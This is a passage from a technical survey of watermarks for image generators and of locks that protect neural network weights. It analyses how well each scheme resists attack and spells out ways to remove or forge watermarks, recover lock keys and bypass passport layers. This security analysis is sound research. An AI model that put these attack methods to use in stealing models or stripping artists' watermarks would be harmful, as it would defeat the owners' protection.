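Here F_ℓ is the original block, s_ℓ is the number of the selected adapter and α is a fixed strength. The key determines the selection. It is a string of M bits, cut into one chunk per block. Since a choice among P adapters takes log₂ P bits,

M = L log₂ P

In the default version, 14 blocks have four adapters each, and two bits of the key select the adapter for each block, so the key has 28 bits. If it begins 01 11 00, the first three blocks use their second, fourth and first adapters. Each key selects 14 of the model's 56 adapters, which gives 2²⁸, or about 268 million, possible combinations. A new user's key requires no training.

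Adding adapters to each block is an inefficient way to lengthen the key. Going from four to eight per block raises the total from 56 to 112 but lengthens the key only from 28 to 42 bits. With eight adapters per block, a reader network recovered 90% of the bits, compared with 98% in the default version.

### Training the adapters and the reader

The reader takes an image and gives each bit a probability p of being 1. It trains together with the adapters on two losses. The first, L_ver, uses Uchida and colleagues' penalty for wrong bits, averaged over the key. Training distorts the images before they go to the reader, to make the mark more robust. The second loss, L_imp, keeps the mark faint by comparing the marked image with the one that the original model makes from the same prompt and starting noise. The comparison uses the internal features of an image-recognition network, which match human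 judgements of similarity better than raw pixels do. Training minimises L_ver + λL_imp, with λ = 1, and takes about a day on one A100 graphics processor.

The adapters need a fairly high rank. The reader recovered 98% of the bits at rank 64, 91% at rank 16, and only 75% at rank 8.

Fares and colleagues tested MOLM on two versions of Stable Diffusion and on FLUX, a newer and larger generator. The table gives the share of bits read correctly, where guessing would give 50%. Each distortion figure averages the results at a mild and a strong setting. The typical pixel change, as a share of the full brightness range, is calculated from the signal-to-noise ratios they report.

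| Generator | Pixel change | Undistorted | Cropped | Rotated | Resized | Brightened | JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 6.7% | 98% | 91% | 84% | 90% | 95% | 89% |
| FLUX | 2.4% | 93% | 89% | 76% | 82% | 92% | 77% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 1.4% | 91% | 81% | 66% | 79% | 85% | 69% |

The mark was harder to read in the generators where it changed the image less. It had little effect on overall image quality. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images, fell from 29.1 to 27.7 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and from 27.0 to 25.8 for FLUX. A lower FID is better, but these drops are too small to suggest that the mark improves the images.

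### How many bits must match

An unmarked image matches about half of any random key by chance. The probability that it matches at least τ of 28 bits is

FPR(τ) = (1/2²⁸) Σ_{i=τ}^{28} C(28, i)

where C(28, i) is the number of ways to choose i positions out of 28. Fares and colleagues require 20 matches and describe this as a false positive rate of 1%. The formula gives 4,791,323 / 268,435,456, or 1.8%. To stay below 1%, the threshold would have to be 21, which gives 0.6%. The detection rates they report at 1% therefore belong to a slightly more lenient test. This matters little for undistorted images from Stable Diffusion 1.5, where more than 27 bits match on average.

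The threshold has to be much higher when the owner compares an image with many users' keys, because each comparison is another opportunity for a chance match:

| Matches required | False positive rate, one key | False positive rate, 1,000 keys |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.8% | almost 100% |
| 21 | 0.6% | 99.8% |
| 26 | 0.00015% | 0.15% |
| 27 | 0.00001% | 0.01% |

For a test with 1,000 users, Fares and colleagues aimed for a false-match rate of at most 0.1% and required 27 of the 28 bits to match, the lowest threshold that achieves this. An image therefore matches a key if at most one bit is wrong, which gives a false-match rate for one key of (1 + 28)/2²⁸, about 1 in 9 million. For 20,000 unmarked images checked against all 1,000 keys, the formula predicts about two false matches. The reported rate of 0.02% corresponds to four, which is within ordinary variation.

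The calculation is valid as long as the keys are random, because a random key matches about half the places in any string the reader outputs. Like GaussMark's guarantee, however, the result is an average over keys. If the reader tends to return similar strings for unmarked images, a user whose key is close to those strings could be falsely accused repeatedly.

The test used 10,000 marked images, ten per user. These are the shares that passed the threshold:

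| Change to the image | Accepted |
|---|---|
| None | 98.92% |
| JPEG, quality 80 | 96.87% |
| Resized to 70% | 93.68% |
| Rotated by 25° | 90.53% |
| Cropped by 5% | 89.09% |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 88.76% |
| Brightness × 1.5 | 85.16% |
| Brightness × 2 | 51.79% |
| Cropped by 10% | 39.92% |
| Resized to 30% | 0.96% |
| Rotated by 90° | 0.03% |

(The accompanying text puts both brightness changes above 85%, which contradicts the figure for the stronger one.) Images that passed were almost always matched to the right user. The exception was rotation by 90°, where only three images passed and one was matched to the wrong user.

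An attacker can easily cause several of these failures by cropping a tenth of the picture or turning it on its side for a viewer to turn back. The verifier could handle rotation by reading the image in all four orientations, which would raise the false positive rate to about 0.04%, still within the target. Cropping and shrinking are harder to undo because they destroy information.

Attribution would also be less reliable on FLUX, because the reader misreads about two of the 28 bits on average and the threshold allows only one error. If the errors were independent, only about 41% of undistorted images would pass.

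### Attacks on the images

In MOLM's threat model, the attacker has images but not the generator's weights. The owner runs the model on a server, and users send prompts and receive images. *Beyond Semantic Prompts* (2026), which combines a watermark with different image quality for different subscribers, makes a similar assumption. Its attackers try to restore low-quality previews or remove the watermark from images, and only the service provider edits the model.

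A regeneration attack adds noise to a marked image and then removes the noise with another diffusion model, which can erase faint patterns. After this attack, a reader trained on distorted images still recovered 82% to 85% of MOLM's bits, while one trained without distortions recovered 62% to 72%. At 85%, about 24 of the 28 bits are correct, which is enough to detect one known key at a threshold of 21 but far too few to pick out one user among 1,000.

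Averaging attacks exploit watermarks that add nearly the same pattern to every image. Averaging thousands of images blurs their content and leaves the pattern, which the attacker can subtract from marked images or add to unmarked ones. With up to 5,000 images, the attack left at least 96% of MOLM's bits readable, and forged marks matched only 50% of the bits, as expected from guessing. MOLM probably resists the attack because its adapters respond to each image's content, so the pattern varies.

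Fares and colleagues also tested an attack that uses the reader's weights to choose the pixel changes. It pushes each bit's probability p towards 50%, within a limit on the mean squared change. The reader trained on distortions was still 96% accurate at the loosest limit, 0.1 for pixel values between 0 and 1. This is weak evidence that the watermark is robust, because the attack missed much more damaging changes within that limit. A mean squared change of 0.1 is enough to turn a typical photograph into a plain grey rectangle, which contains no key. One likely reason the attack missed such changes is that the gradient of its objective, (p − ½)², is close to zero when the reader is very sure of a bit. An attack that aims for wrong bits could do better.

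### What a holder of the weights can do

MOLM's adapters stay separate from the original weights, so someone with the model files can leave them out. *Learning to Watermark in the Latent Space of Generative Models* (2026) notes that when a watermark runs as a separate step, users of an open model can likewise bypass it by deleting one line of code. The paper instead trains the watermark into the weights of the generator or the decoder.

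A developer could similarly merge the 14 adapters for one key into MOLM's decoder and release only the result. The user could no longer detach the adapters, but could replace the whole decoder with a public one. *AquaLoRA* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) measured how much such a replacement changes Stable Diffusion's images. With four alternative decoders, the perceptual distance from the original image was between 0.013 and 0.033, where identical images score zero. The custom styles and characters that people add to Stable Diffusion are mostly in the U-Net, so a user who replaces the decoder keeps them.

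Fares and colleagues tried moving MOLM's adapters to the U-Net. This allowed 108-bit keys, but FID rose by 4.15 and the content of the pictures changed. They left that version for future work.

### Tying the mark to a style

AquaLoRA puts its watermark in the U-Net, so that discarding the marked part also means discarding the custom style. It first trains a pair of networks, one that turns a 48-bit message into a faint pattern in the latent and one that reads the message from the finished image. It then trains a single rank-320 adapter to reproduce the pattern. In the notation of the first section, the offset is

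ΔW = BSA,  S = diag(1 + (1/√48) Σᵢ bᵢvᵢ)

where bᵢ is the i-th bit of the message and vᵢ is a trained list of 320 numbers. MOLM switches between adapters, whereas AquaLoRA changes the strength of each of the 320 rank-one products that make up one adapter. The owner computes S for a customer's message and merges ΔW into the weights.

During training, the altered U-Net receives a noisy latent that already contains the pattern. It has to predict the same noise that the original U-Net predicts for the same latent without it, so it learns to keep the pattern as part of the picture. When Feng and colleagues used the standard training objective instead, the reader recovered only 48% of the bits, no better than guessing.

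With AquaLoRA, the watermark reader recovered 95.8% of the bits, and the rate stayed between 95.3% and 95.9% when the decoder was replaced. To keep the false positive rate below one in a million for a 48-bit message, at least 41 bits (85.4%) must match. At that threshold, the owner could detect 99.0% of undistorted images and 90.6% of distorted ones. But the perceptual distance between marked and unmarked images was 0.201, several times the effect of replacing the decoder.

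An attacker can still target the U-Net in several ways. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned one watermarked model on ordinary captioned photographs, and both the watermark and the model's cartoon style faded. They argue that an attacker rarely has the artist's own training images. However, someone with enough similar images might weaken the watermark and keep the style.

Two customers can also average their copies. In a test, the bits on which their two messages agreed usually survived, and the others became random. Two random 48-bit messages agree in about 24 places, so the averaged model's images would match each customer's message in those 24 places and, by chance, in about half of the other 24, for a total of about 36. Since the threshold is 41, the standard test would identify neither customer. The owner would have to search for pairs of customers, which allows many more chance matches.

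Another weakness is that every image with a given message contains the same pattern. Feng and colleagues accept that averaging many latents could expose it, but say the attacker would need many comparable unmarked images. Someone who has the weights can at least generate as many marked images as they like.

Artists now often share a style as an adapter, which a buyer can attach to an unmarked base model. *AuthenLoRA* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2025) therefore trains the style and the watermark into the same adapter. The offset again has the form BSA, and a small network computes S from the user's message. One loss trains the adapter to produce the style, and another trains it to produce a pattern like AquaLoRA's. Because B and A serve both purposes, no component contains only the watermark.

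The style loss pulls the prediction towards the noise in the artist's images, while the watermark loss pulls the same prediction towards the base model's. Training eventually weights the two losses equally, which puts the best compromise halfway between the two targets, so the watermark loss should weaken the style. The quality measures show no such effect. FID against the artists' images was 68.3 with the watermark and 69.0 without it.

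The reader recovered 98.9% of the bits from undistorted images and 95.3% from distorted ones. Shi and colleagues also tested changes to the adapter itself. Combining it with five other style adapters left more than 90% of the bits readable. Setting the smallest 70% of its weights to zero left 95% readable, but zeroing more damaged the style. The mark also survived storage at four bits per weight. They tested neither fine-tuning, which damaged AquaLoRA, nor averaging two customers' copies.

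When a style adapter and a watermark adapter were trained separately and used together, 96.1% of the bits were readable, and the owner could still detect the watermark in every image. Joint training is therefore useful mainly because it stops the buyer from leaving the watermark out. One drawback is a larger file, 413 megabytes at the default rank of 320. At rank 64 the file is 83 megabytes, close to the usual size, and 94.8% of the bits are readable, but at rank 32 the watermark fails.

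Shi and colleagues also report that AuthenLoRA wrongly flagged 1.15% of unmarked images, while AquaLoRA flagged all of them. Their test counted any message other than all zeros or all ones as a watermark, so a decoder that returns random bits for unmarked images would wrongly flag almost all of them. An owner who compares the message with registered keys avoids this problem, as the binomial calculation shows.

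### A reusable ownership adapter

AuthenLoRA has to train a new watermark for every style. *LoRA-Key* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead trains one watermark adapter K per artist and adds it to each style adapter S the artist releases. The model runs with the weights θ + αS + γK, where α and γ set their strengths. Protecting ten adapters took 5.1 hours, versus 153.7 for AuthenLoRA.

K has to work with styles it has never met. To reduce interference, training computes two gradients, g_wm for the watermark and g_sem for keeping the image's content unchanged, and removes from the first its component along the second:

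g = g_wm − (g_wm·g_sem / |g_sem|²) g_sem

If g_wm = (3, 1) and g_sem = (1, 0), the result is (0, 1). The two gradients have the same sign in the first entry, but the formula still removes that part, so it blocks changes that would help the content as well as those that would harm it.

On adapters trained to depict particular subjects, the reader recovered 98.2% of the bits, and FID rose from 17.5 to 18.7. Wang and colleagues then ran three kinds of removal test:

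| Test | Bits read correctly | Images detected |
|---|---|---|
| Image distortions, average of eight | 97.9% | 100% |
| Three fine-tuned base models | 90.7% to 94.0% | 92% to 97% |
| Five adapters combined | 94.4% | close to 100% |

These tests mostly cover ordinary use. In the second, they attached the watermark adapter to base models that other people had fine-tuned, but they did not try to remove the mark by fine-tuning the adapter itself. Their threat model also lists pruning, but they report no result for it.

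More importantly, they did not test whether an attacker can separate K from S. If the artist distributes the two as separate files, the attacker can leave K out. A combined file may store their thin matrices side by side, and then removal means deleting K's columns and rows. The artist can prevent this by releasing only the sum S + K, but the same K is in every release. Here is a small case with two styles, where every adapter has rank one:

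```
S1 + K = | 1  2  0 |        S2 + K = | 0  0  0 |
         | 0  0  0 |                 | 0  1  3 |
         | 1  1  1 |                 | 1  1  1 |
```

The shared third row is K. In a real network, the adapters do not line up with rows, but the same method works. If S₁, S₂ and K each have rank 64, each released sum changes a layer's output along 128 directions, and the 64 that both sums share belong to K. Subtracting one sum from the other gives S₁ − S₂, which reveals the directions of the styles. The attacker can then split S₁ + K into its two parts with linear algebra alone, provided the three adapters' directions do not overlap. Rounding and similarity between the styles would make the split less exact. An attacker who recovers K can also forge the watermark by adding K to an unrelated adapter, so that its images appear to come from the artist.

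## Locking a model by hiding or altering its weights

A lock, unlike a watermark, is meant to stop a thief from using the model. In the simplest kind, the owner removes or changes some of the weights so that the model fails. The owner then gives the correct values only to authorised users.

*Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) defines the key of such a lock as a set of pairs (i, vᵢ), where i is the position of a weight and vᵢ is its correct value. Locking sets each of these weights to zero, and unlocking writes the correct values back. If the weights are (0.2, −0.1, 0.9, 0.3) and the key is {(3, 0.9)}, the locked file contains (0.2, −0.1, 0, 0.3). Other locks put wrong values at the key's positions instead of zeros.

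A lock must meet two requirements. Without the key, the model's error must be at least some large value M, ideally as high as for random guessing. With the key, the error must be at most a small value ε₀. The second requirement is easy to meet because unlocking restores the original weights. The first applies to the locked file as the owner releases it, but an attacker with access to the weights can change that file.

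### Encrypting every weight

Alam, Saha and colleagues (2020), in *Deep-Lock*, alter all the weights. A procedure called a key schedule expands one master key into a separate key kᵢ for each weight wᵢ. The locked weight is

wᵢ′ = S(wᵢ ⊕ kᵢ)

where ⊕ flips each bit of wᵢ for which kᵢ has a 1, and S is a fixed substitution table. The table and the key schedule come from AES, a standard cipher. If eight bits of a weight are 01010011 and the key is 11001010, the flips give 10011001, which the AES table replaces with 11101110. An authorised user reverses the two steps.

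Alam and colleagues tested three small image classifiers with between 86,166 and 1.25 million weights. The correct key restored the original accuracy, while 100 random wrong keys gave, on average, the same accuracy as random guessing. The device stores only the master key and decrypts the weights again for every query so that the unlocked model does not stay in memory. Repeated decryption added little time for the two smaller models and noticeably more for the largest.

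They also fine-tuned the locked models on 10% of the training data, but accuracy stayed at the level of guessing. A similar attack on an earlier hardware-based lock had reached 82.43% accuracy on Fashion-MNIST (clothing pictures in ten classes) and 78.53% on CIFAR-10. However, encrypted weights are a very bad starting point for training. If they are ordinary 32-bit floating-point numbers, about half have a magnitude above 2, and some are dozens of orders of magnitude larger. An attacker would do better to discard them and start from small random weights. The stolen file then saves the thief almost no training, which is what a lock should achieve.

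The encryption is much weaker than AES, which repeats its substitutions over at least ten rounds and mixes the bits in between. Here, anyone who knows one original weight can calculate its key as kᵢ = S⁻¹(wᵢ′) ⊕ wᵢ. Because the AES key schedule is reversible, four known 32-bit weights are enough to reveal a 128-bit master key if the keys kᵢ are consecutive pieces of the schedule's output. An attacker could get these weights from a public model if the owner had fine-tuned that model and left one layer unchanged.

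### Taking out the largest weights

An earlier paper by the AdaLoc team, Wang, Ma and colleagues, in *CoreLocker* (2024), withholds about 5% of the weights. In a convolutional network, the method has three steps:

1. Add up the absolute values of the weights in each filter.
2. Set the filters with the largest totals to zero.
3. Set to zero the weights in the next layer that use those filters' outputs.

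The removed weights are the key. The owner can also rank the filters by the multipliers in the normalisation layers, which avoids adding up the weights. Neither version needs data or training. The method is the reverse of pruning, which removes a model's smallest weights because the model hardly needs them.

| Model and dataset | Original accuracy | Random 5% removed | Largest 5% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
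| VGG-19, Fashion-MNIST | 93.50% | 82.30% | 9.72% |
| DenseNet-40, CIFAR-10 | 94.04% | 87.41% | 10.00% |
| ResNet-164, CIFAR-100 | 76.02% | 62.79% | 1.01% |
| Vision Transformer, CIFAR-100 | 81.4% | – | 1.4% |
| BERT, news in four classes | 87.2% | – | 25.3% |

All the locked models do about as well as guessing. An owner can also remove fewer weights and release a weaker model as a free sample. ResNet-164's accuracy was 73.3% with 0.05% of its weights removed, 51.9% with 0.5% removed and 24.4% with 1% removed.

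Wang and colleagues support the method with theorems, but these do not prove that a locked model fails, so the evidence that the lock works comes from the experiments. The first theorem gives an upper limit on the variance of the model's output, which falls as large weights disappear. But a smaller output does not necessarily mean worse answers. In a ReLU network without biases, for example, halving every weight in 16 layers divides all the class scores by 65,536, and the same class still has the highest score. A second theorem is presented as a lower bound on the damage, but it shows that the damage exceeds a given size with *at most* a certain probability, and a guarantee would need "at least".

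The key can be too large for protected memory. The AdaLoc paper puts the protected memory available to a secure application at about 10 megabytes. At two bytes per value, that is enough for a key containing 5% of the weights in a 100-million-weight model, but the same share of a seven-billion-weight model would take up 700 megabytes. The unlocked weights also need protection, since a customer who can read them can copy the working model.

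An attacker can see which weights are missing because they are zero. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this in the AdaLoc paper and suggest protecting only the values. To test CoreLocker, they pruned up to 40% of the weights, which restored at most about one percentage point of accuracy. This is expected, because pruning removes more weights, while the attacker needs to replace some. Fine-tuning on 5% of the CIFAR-10 training images raised accuracy by 15 to 17 points, and using 10% raised it by 24 to 30 points, to as much as 40%.

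A better attack may recover more. If a unit contributes b·ReLU(ax) to the output, the gradient for a is proportional to b, and the gradient for b is proportional to ReLU(ax). CoreLocker sets both a and b to zero, so both gradients are zero and training cannot change either weight (unless the unit has a bias that keeps it active). An attacker could first replace the zeros with small random numbers, then train only those weights and leave the other 95% unchanged. Wang and colleagues do not say that their attacker did this.

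### Perturbing a few dozen weights

Xue, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *AdvParams*, lock a model by changing as few as 23 weights. The owner needs about 300 labelled images and repeats these steps:

1. Calculate how fast the model's error on the images changes with each weight in a chosen layer.
2. Pick the weight with the strongest effect, and move it in the direction that increases the error. The size of the step is 7% of the range of weights in the layer.
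3. If the new value is too close to the edge of that range, or outside it, bring it back inside.
4. Record the position and the change, and stop when the error passes a threshold.

If a layer's weights lie between −0.5 and 0.5, each step is 0.07, and no changed weight may exceed ±0.45 at the usual setting. The key consists of the positions of the changed weights and the total change to each. An authorised user subtracts these changes once, so the unlocked model runs at its normal speed.

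| Dataset and model | Weights changed | Original accuracy | Locked | After fine-tuning | After adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, DenseNet | 23 of 329,677 | 91.01% | 10.36% | 51.14% | 56.28% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 47 of 850,864 | 92.02% | 10.86% | 43.80% | 62.03% |
| Traffic signs, AlexNet | 48 of 23,398,080 | 94.85% | 6.94% | 61.66% | 63.92% |

The keys are small. In the DenseNet model, each pair of a position (19 bits) and a value (32 bits) takes 51 bits, so the whole key fits into 147 bytes.

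In *CoreLocker*, Wang and colleagues warn that attackers can find perturbed weights by looking for outlying values. Step 3 defends against this, and the distribution of weights in the locked models looked unchanged. Pruning did not restore accuracy, which stayed below 18% whether the attacker removed 10% or 90% of the weights, because the changed weights are not especially small.

The adaptive attack is more successful. The attacker uses the owner's method to find the weights that most affect the error, then subtracts the change given by the formula. This restored accuracy to between 56% and 64%. Xue and colleagues count this as a successful defence, but a lock that should reduce a ten-class model to guessing has failed if the model is right 62% of the time. An attacker could also fine-tune the result, but Xue and colleagues do not report this combination.

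Fine-tuning alone might also have reached higher accuracy. It used only a tenth of the test set (1,000 images each for Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10), and accuracy on Fashion-MNIST was still rising at the end, from 44.02% to 51.14% over the last ten of the 100 passes.

The attacker may also be able to narrow the search to one layer. Changing weights only in AlexNet's first layer reduced accuracy to 12.64%, whereas changing them in any one of the other seven layers had hardly any effect. The changes to the first layer therefore probably cause most of the accuracy loss in the locked AlexNet.

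### Updating a locked model

Owners often fine-tune a model after releasing it, and this can undo a lock. AdaLoc, the method in *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free*, selects 5% of the weights in the same way as CoreLocker and trains only those. The other 95% never change, so the locked file stays the same after an update, and the owner sends authorised users new values for the key. On the new task, the updated model must fail without the new key and work with it.

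For this to be useful, training 5% of the weights has to work about as well as training all of them. Let θ̂ be the weights after full fine-tuning and θ̃ the weights after training only the key. Wang and colleagues prove that the two models' outputs differ by at most ε if

|θ̃ − θ̂| ≤ ε / (B_σ^(L−1) · B_θ^(L−1) · B_x)

Here L is the number of layers, and B_x is the largest size of an input. B_σ is the most the activation function can amplify a difference (1 for ReLU), and B_θ is the most a layer's matrix can stretch a vector. The result holds with a stated probability if the weights have no heavy tails.

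The condition is very sensitive to B_θ. If B_θ is 2 and the network has 16 layers, the permitted distance is ε/32,768. Wang and colleagues expect B_θ to be at most 1 in practice. For a VGG-16 model on CIFAR-100, they measured a distance of 0.51 against a limit of 0.96. But they estimated the constants from averages, whereas the theorem requires maximum values. The theorem also covers only the quality that authorised users get and does not address attackers.

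Training the key worked about as well as full fine-tuning for images. ResNet-152 reached 88.88% on CIFAR-100, compared with 87.35% for full fine-tuning and 28.57% for training a random 5% of the weights. Text models did almost as well as with full fine-tuning, or slightly better, on two of three datasets, but lost up to 8.3 points on the third, a set of tweets.

To compare locks, Wang and colleagues locked a ResNet-152 trained on handwritten digits, adapted it to other datasets, and measured its accuracy without the key. NNSplitter, another lock, uses reinforcement learning to choose the secret weights.

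| Lock | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvParams | 87.19% | 91.80% | 87.01% |
| NNSplitter | 90.29% | 93.40% | 86.20% |
| CoreLocker | 81.71% | 80.07% | 76.26% |
| AdaLoc | 10.01% | 10.00% | 1.02% |

AdaLoc is the only lock that still works after the update. With the key, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 91.26%, three points below the other methods. The owner of a CoreLocker model could keep the lock working by extracting a new key after each update, which requires no data or training. However, the owner would then have to redistribute the whole model, while AdaLoc requires redistributing only the key.

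Because AdaLoc updates only the key, the other 95% of the weights contain nothing about the new task. If the original model is public, as the starting models in most of these experiments were, an attacker can use it to fill in the missing weights and get a working model for the old task, but still has to learn the new task from other data. In this respect AdaLoc resembles the withheld capability modules described in a later section, except that those leave the rest of the model usable.

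Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned locked AdaLoc models on up to 20% of the training data. Accuracy reached at most 6.1% on CIFAR-100 and, on the two ten-class datasets, 26.6% (CIFAR-10) and 28.3% (Fashion-MNIST). The Fashion-MNIST result is suspiciously low, because 12,000 labelled clothing images are normally enough to train a much better classifier from scratch. The attack may have failed because of the zero gradients described above. Wang and colleagues leave to future work any attack that exploits the rule for choosing the key.

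### A lock that opens to a secret pattern

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, in *Staining and locking computer vision models without retraining* (2025), put the key in the input. An authorised user pastes a small patch into the corner of each image, and the locked model then works. The owner edits the weights directly and needs neither training nor data. (The next section covers locks that train a model to expect a key signal during its computation.)

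The lock has two parts. The first is a detector unit with a random weight vector. A random direction in a high-dimensional space is almost perpendicular to most others, so the detector responds weakly to ordinary images. The owner uses gradient ascent to find a patch that produces a strong response, then scales the unit so it outputs zero for ordinary images and a positive number γ when the patch is present. The second part is a set of edited weights in the later layers that carry this signal to the end of the network.

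The second part, the disruptor, replaces the biases b of the last layer with a random vector r. The owner sets the weights that connect the detector's signal to the class scores to c = (b − r)/γ. With the patch, the detector's signal is γ, so the last layer adds γc + r, which equals b. For example, with three classes, b = (0.1, 0.3, −0.2), r = (9, −4, 2) and γ = 2, c is (−4.45, 2.15, −1.1). Without the patch, the last layer adds 9 to the first class's score, and the model almost always predicts that class. With the patch, the layer adds (−8.9, 4.3, −2.2) + (9, −4, 2), which equals b.

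This version does not suit object detectors, which may identify a small object without using the corner of the image. For these, Sutton and colleagues use a squeeze-and-excite block, a common component that averages each channel over the whole image and uses the averages to rescale the channels. The patch can then affect every part of the image. The supplement to *Staining and locking computer vision models without retraining* describes a lock for a face generator, which adds 20 entries to the generator's random input where the user puts the key.

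With the patch, the locked image classifiers were close to their original accuracy. One object detector, Faster R-CNN, lost more, apparently because the signal did not fully switch off the disruptor. Early layers have too few dimensions for a reliable patch detector, while a patch detector in a late layer requires a patch that covers more of the image.

Sutton and colleagues prove a limit on how often an ordinary image sets off the detector by chance. Let the internal features of ordinary images have n dimensions, mean μ and total variance V. A random unit vector picks up V/n of the variance on average. Chebyshev's inequality says that a quantity differs from its mean by more than t with probability at most its variance divided by t². For a detection threshold Δ greater than |μ|, this gives

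P(false detection) ≤ V / (n(Δ − |μ|)²)

The published formula gives a slightly lower value because of an error in an integral, but the difference is negligible when n is large. For a 3 × 3 filter over 128 channels, n = 1,152, so if V is 100 and Δ − |μ| is 10, the limit is about 0.09%. The owner must draw the detector at random, independently of the images, and the limit is an average over possible detectors.

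A second theorem covers one fixed detector and uses a sample of test inputs. If none of 2,000 inputs sets off the detector, the formula gives a limit of 4.3%. This limit can hold only with high probability, because any finite sample can be unrepresentative, though Sutton and colleagues describe it as guaranteed.

Neither theorem limits what an attacker can do with the weights. The file contains both r and c, and b = r + γc, so an attacker who has found the detector's channel needs only γ to recover b. The attacker can try different values of γ on a few labelled images and keep the one that gives the best accuracy. This undermines Sutton and colleagues' argument that deleting the detector is useless because the disruptor would stay on, and that nobody can recover b without knowing γ. The attacker could also make a working patch by gradient ascent, as the owner did.

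The lock therefore depends on hiding the detector. Sutton and colleagues suggest adding small random values to the edited weights and using several interacting detectors and disruptors. They say even mild attempts to hide a lock make it hard to find.

### Guessing a key one bit at a time

Basak, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Attack on a PUF-based Secure Binary Neural Network*, broke a lock that another group had proposed for small devices. The lock protects a digit classifier whose weights are all +1 or −1. Its key comes from a physically unclonable function (PUF), a circuit that turns tiny manufacturing differences between chips into a fixed string of bits. Each of the 256 bits determines whether the lock swaps two neighbouring columns in a layer's weight matrix. Each swap causes the next layer to receive its inputs in the wrong order.

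Basak and colleagues assumed that the attacker can read the scrambled weights and has 5,000 labelled images. The attack starts with a key of all zeros. For each bit, it measures the model's accuracy with and without the swap and keeps the better option. This takes at most 512 measurements, whereas trying every key would take 2²⁵⁶. The attacker can also test several bits together, which allows for interactions between them but takes longer:

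| Bits tested together | Measurements | Key bits recovered | Accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | 85.14% | 93.47% | 7 minutes |
| 4 | 1,024 | 85.63% | 93.63% | 15 minutes |
| 8 | 8,192 | 86.99% | 93.92% | 59 minutes |

The original model was 96.45% accurate, and the locked one was about 58% accurate. A new network trained on the same 5,000 images reached only 59%, so the stolen file was far more useful to the attacker than the images alone.

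Basak and colleagues used the same key for all three layers. The lock's designers assumed separate keys when they estimated its strength at 2⁷⁶⁸ combinations. With separate keys, the attacker would have three times as many bits to find. Each correct guess would also affect accuracy less while the other layers remained scrambled, so the attack might recover fewer bits.

### Why a small key is easy to relearn

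*CoreLocker* and *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* both cite an estimate that a supercomputer would need millions of years to crack a locked network. For AdvParams, there are about 10¹⁰⁴ ways to choose 23 positions among 329,677, even before the attacker guesses any values. These numbers matter only if a wrong guess reveals nothing about the right one. With a good cipher, a key with one wrong bit produces the same kind of nonsense as a random key. A neural network usually gets worse gradually as the number of errors in the key grows. With about 38 of its 256 key bits wrong, the binary network still classified 93% of digits correctly, so an attacker can improve a guess a little at a time. Gradients make the search faster, because a single calculation estimates the effect of a small change to each weight.

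The attacker also does not need the owner's exact values. Many settings of the missing weights may give good answers, and if there are only a few weights to set, a small number of labelled examples may be enough to find one. Most of what the owner paid to train is still in the file. The fine-tuning tests on CIFAR-10 are consistent with this:

| Lock | Weights left unchanged | Attacker's images | Accuracy after fine-tuning |
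|---|---|---|---|
| Deep-Lock | none | 5,000 | about 10% |
| AdaLoc | 95% | up to 10,000 | at most 26.6% |
| CoreLocker | 95% | 5,000 | 34% to 40% |
| AdvParams | 99.99% | 1,000 | 43.8% |

The attacker recovered the most accuracy from AdvParams, which has the smallest key, despite having the fewest images. The networks and training settings differed, so the table does not isolate the effect of key size. Of these groups, only Basak and colleagues report how well the attacker would have done by training a new model on the same images, a comparison that shows how much the locked file still helps a thief.

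## Training a model to work only when a key signal is injected

The locks in the previous section mostly hide or alter weights that the model needs. A developer can also release every weight but train the model to give good answers only when a secret signal enters the computation as it runs. The attacker then has no weights to restore and must find either the signal or a way to do without it.

### Passport layers

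Image classifiers usually normalise the output of each convolutional layer. For every channel (the output of one filter), the network adjusts the values to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. It then multiplies them by a scale s and adds a shift t. Training normally sets these two numbers, and the model file contains them.

In 2019, Fan and colleagues replaced some normalisation layers with passport layers, which calculate s and t from a secret input called the passport:

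s = average of (W ∗ P_s),  t = average of (W ∗ P_t)

P_s and P_t are the two halves of the passport, and W ∗ P is the output of the preceding filter when it processes the passport instead of an image. Suppose a filter looks at one pixel at a time and gives its two input channels the weights 2 and −1. If the right passport's channels average 0.5 and 0.3, s is 2 × 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.7. A wrong passport with averages of 0.1 and 0.9 gives −0.7. If the shift is zero, a normalised value of 1.5 becomes 1.05 with the right passport and −1.05 with the wrong one, and a ReLU then turns the negative value into zero.

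A penalty during training also makes the signs of the scales encode a signature, one bit per channel, so a layer with 256 channels can hold 32 characters.

In one version of the scheme, users receive the passport with the model and need it for every query, so the passport acts as a lock. In the other two, users run the model without the passport, which the owner keeps as proof of ownership. The locked ResNet-18 was 94.62% accurate on CIFAR-10, compared with 94.85% for an unprotected one. Training took 18% longer and queries about 10% longer. Random passports reduced accuracy to about 10%, the level of guessing.

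But the passport affects the model only through s and t, so an attacker can search for those numbers directly. Fan and colleagues tried this with the full training set, keeping the other weights fixed, and reached at most 84% accuracy with AlexNet and 70% with ResNet-18. They count the attack as a failure because the real passport gives better results. That difference may be enough to settle an ownership dispute, but the passport mostly fails as a lock if a thief can run a ten-class model at 84% accuracy without it.

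### Forging a passport

Fan and colleagues' attack probably fell short because scales rarely change sign during training. To go from 0.3 to −0.3, a scale must pass through zero, where its channel carries no information about the image.

Chen, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Ambiguity Attack Against Passport-based DNN Intellectual Property Protection Schemes*, found a way around this. The stolen file shows where the passport layers are, because the scales and shifts are missing there. The attacker puts ordinary normalisation layers in those places, with every scale at 1 and every shift at 0, and leaves the other weights unchanged. A small added network then adjusts all the scales in a layer together:

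s″ = s + W₂ᵀ·LeakyReLU(W₁ᵀs + b₁) + b₂

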